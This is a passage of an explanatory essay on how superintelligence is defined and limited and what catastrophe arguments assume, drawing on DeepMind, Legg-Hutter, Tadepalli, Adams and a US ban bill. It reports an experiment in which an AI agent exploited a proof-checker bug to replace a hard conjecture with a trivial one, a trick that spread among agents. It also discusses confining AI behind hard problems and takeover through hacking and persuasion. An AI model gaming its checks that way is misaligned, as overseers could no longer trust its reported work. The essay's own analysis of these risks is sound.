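In a decade, 20,000 experts do 200,000 years of work. A mind running a million times faster than ours would need 73 days to do the same amount, within DeepMind's limit of one year. But if it began as the mind of a typical person, it might never have the ideas that the experts would.

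The Legg-Hutter score does not depend on how long an agent takes to act, because the environment waits for it. A system that took a century over every answer could score close to the maximum. It would be extremely valuable to a civilisation that could wait, but it could not hold a conversation, drive a car or respond to a rival. Although neither Good's nor Bostrom's definition mentions time, the system would fail both because so many human tasks have deadlines.

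In one year, a million copies of a typical person would work five times as many hours as DeepMind's experts do in ten years. Whether those hours are enough depends on how researchers' contributions combine. In a standard economic model, the contributions add up. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under this model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

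Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI copies can do a share α of the tasks and people do the rest. Even with unlimited copies, the output can be at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the same people would produce without AI. The number σ describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. Copies that could do half of the tasks would then multiply output by no more than about 6, and copies that could do nine tenths by no more than about 370. With no people to do the remaining tasks, output would be zero. So a million ordinary copies would be a superintelligence only if an ordinary person could learn, with enough study, to do everything the experts do. The model covers AI research alone, and some fields may divide up more easily.

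Uneven ability is the most realistic of the difficulties. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that two new models scored near chance at choosing between research proposals. OpenAI acknowledges in *AI progress and recommendations* that its systems can beat the smartest people in some intellectual competitions but are still "spikey", with serious weaknesses.

Definitions that require superiority on "virtually all" tasks exclude a machine that excels at some tasks and fails at others, but definitions based on average performance might not. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks and people score 0.5 on each. A machine that scores 1 on six tasks and 0 on the other four averages 0.6, which is better than people, though it could not replace anyone whose job needs all ten. Whether a machine meets the "virtually all" standard also depends on how tasks are divided, since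 mathematics could count as one domain or about sixty.

The lookup table passes every test because all four definitions ignore how a system finds its answers. In the Legg-Hutter formula, an agent is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, which is equivalent to a table. The simplest remedy is to require that the system be physically possible, which would rule out the table.

No machine could ever beat people who were allowed to use it, because they could always pass on its answers. Limiting people to the tools available at a fixed date solves this, but then a present-day company with strong AI might count as a superintelligence even if the AI alone did not. This result is fairly reasonable, because such a company could do most of what people hope or fear a superintelligence would do.

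DeepMind's definition handles these cases best because it sets a deadline, specifies the date of the tools humans may use, and allows for groups. It sets a higher bar than most people have in mind. A weaker definition is fine for many purposes, as long as it also states whom the system must beat, what tools those people may use, and how much time is allowed.

### What a superintelligence still could not do

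None of these definitions should require a machine to know or do everything. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list six kinds of limit.

| Limit | What it means for a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Physics | It could not send signals faster than light, or exceed the physical limits on computing, erasing and storing information |
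| Real time | It would have to wait for any experiment that it could not simulate precisely enough |
| Physical manipulation | It could not make every arrangement of matter that is logically possible, and building things would take time and energy |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements would limit what it could predict and control |
| Complexity | Some problems would take too long to solve exactly, though approximate answers are often good |
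| Logic | It could not decide every case of the halting problem or prove every mathematical truth |

They add that it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat, such as restoring pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

Removing carbon dioxide from the air, which is part of the climate example, shows why. The air now holds about 1.1 trillion tonnes more carbon dioxide than it did before the industrial age. By the laws of thermodynamics, separating that much from the air takes at least 5 × 10²⁰ joules, slightly less than the world uses in a year. The oceans would release more carbon dioxide as the level in the air fell, so the full job would take more energy. The laws of physics therefore permit it, but we can't tell from them whether any machine could find an affordable method, or how long the equipment would take to build. What people can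 do within those laws depends on inventions that nobody has made yet.

### Whether the word has any content

Keith Adams of the venture firm Pebblebed doubts that any definition will work. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that mathematics and computer science have no concept corresponding to intelligence that would let anyone prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test for it. He thinks abbreviations such as "ASI" merely make the subject sound technical.

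Adams would rather talk about hardness in the complexity-theory sense, because a hard problem is hard for any mind. He complains that people who argue about superintelligence assume it has godlike computing power and then discuss only how it might get control of the physical world. He suggests confining AI systems behind hard problems, much as cryptographers use such problems to protect messages.

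Adams's claim about mathematics goes too far. The Legg-Hutter score is an exact definition, and Hutter and others have proved theorems about it, including some that count against it. Adams could reply that nobody can use the score to test a real machine, but hardness has a similar gap, since complexity theory has no theorem about how hard it is to win an election or talk a guard into opening a door. Hard problems also limit people as much as machines, so hardness does not measure how far a machine could get ahead of us.

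Hard problems can confine a system only if it has no way round them. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one and so avoid proving the original. The trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

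Adams has a stronger case against attaching numbers to intelligence. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans in every field. Intelligence has no unit for measuring a thousandfold difference, so the phrase can only mean "very much smarter". Adams also has a point that anyone who proposes extreme measures should offer something testable, although governments regulate many dangers without a mathematical proof.

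*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) had already parodied this style of argument on April Fools' Day 2017. It gives seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a person. One argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and that any machine would be larger than a person on some measures and smaller on others.

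Another of their arguments, which resembles Deutsch's, is that people are universally large because they can stand on chairs or climb on one another's shoulders. Human towers have reached 12 metres. They also point out that no machine could be larger than the same machine together with a person, which is the problem of people with strong AI applied to size.

A container ship is obviously larger than a person, although nobody has agreed on a measure of largeness. A word can be vague in borderline cases and still apply clearly in others. The lack of an agreed measure of intelligence is therefore no reason to think that superintelligence is impossible.

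But intelligence may be less like size than the parody implies. Very large objects, such as ships, tend to be taller, wider and heavier than people, while a machine can be strong in some mental abilities and weak in others. Garfinkel and colleagues give the example of lamp posts, which are taller than people but not larger overall. Today's AI models might be more like lamp posts than ships, and the parody doesn't show whether that will change.

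### What arguments about catastrophe need

The basic argument for catastrophic risk is that somebody will build a system much more capable than people, that its goals will differ from ours and that it will get its way. The strength of this argument depends on what "much more capable" means.

Superintelligence could mean an advantage over human institutions at the tasks that decide a conflict, such as breaking into computers, persuading people, planning, raising money and designing weapons. Such a system might be dangerous even if it wrote dull novels and could not tell a good research proposal from a bad one. But a system that beat the experts of 2010 might fail against the governments of its own time, which would have strong AI themselves. DeepMind's threshold could therefore be too high or too low as a warning sign.

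A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tries to deal with this by banning dangerous systems whether or not they are generally intelligent. According to the summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sanders's office, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes a narrower ban on systems that *exceed* people across *most* domains or can destroy or disempower humanity.

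The difference matters because some of today's models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks. The clause about disempowerment avoids defining intelligence, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so officials would have to judge from its performance on smaller tasks, such as breaking into a test network.

Other arguments assume a machine much closer to the ideal, one that foresees its opponents' moves years ahead, designs a weapon that works the first time without experiments, or can persuade anybody of anything. The limits on prediction, data and experiments are strong reasons to doubt these scenarios, and Adams is right that people who describe them often assume the machine can do too much. If only a system like that could cause a catastrophe, catastrophe would be less likely and probably further off.

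The basic argument does not depend on such a machine, but its conclusion is less certain if the advantage is smaller. The United States had far more firepower and money than North Vietnam and still lost the war. A system with a clear lead over human institutions might also fail if its opponents had good AI of their own, noticed the threat early and could cut off its computers. The outcome would be almost certain with a near-ideal machine, but people are much less likely to build one.

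The choice between these readings affects what governments should watch for. If an advantage over institutions is enough to make a system dangerous, the useful tests pit its hacking, persuasion and planning against defenders with current tools, and waiting until a system meets anyone's definition of superintelligence would be a mistake. If only a near-ideal machine is dangerous, the warning signs would be accurate long-range predictions and new inventions that work without trial and error. No system has shown either in general, which would be reassuring if the second reading were right.
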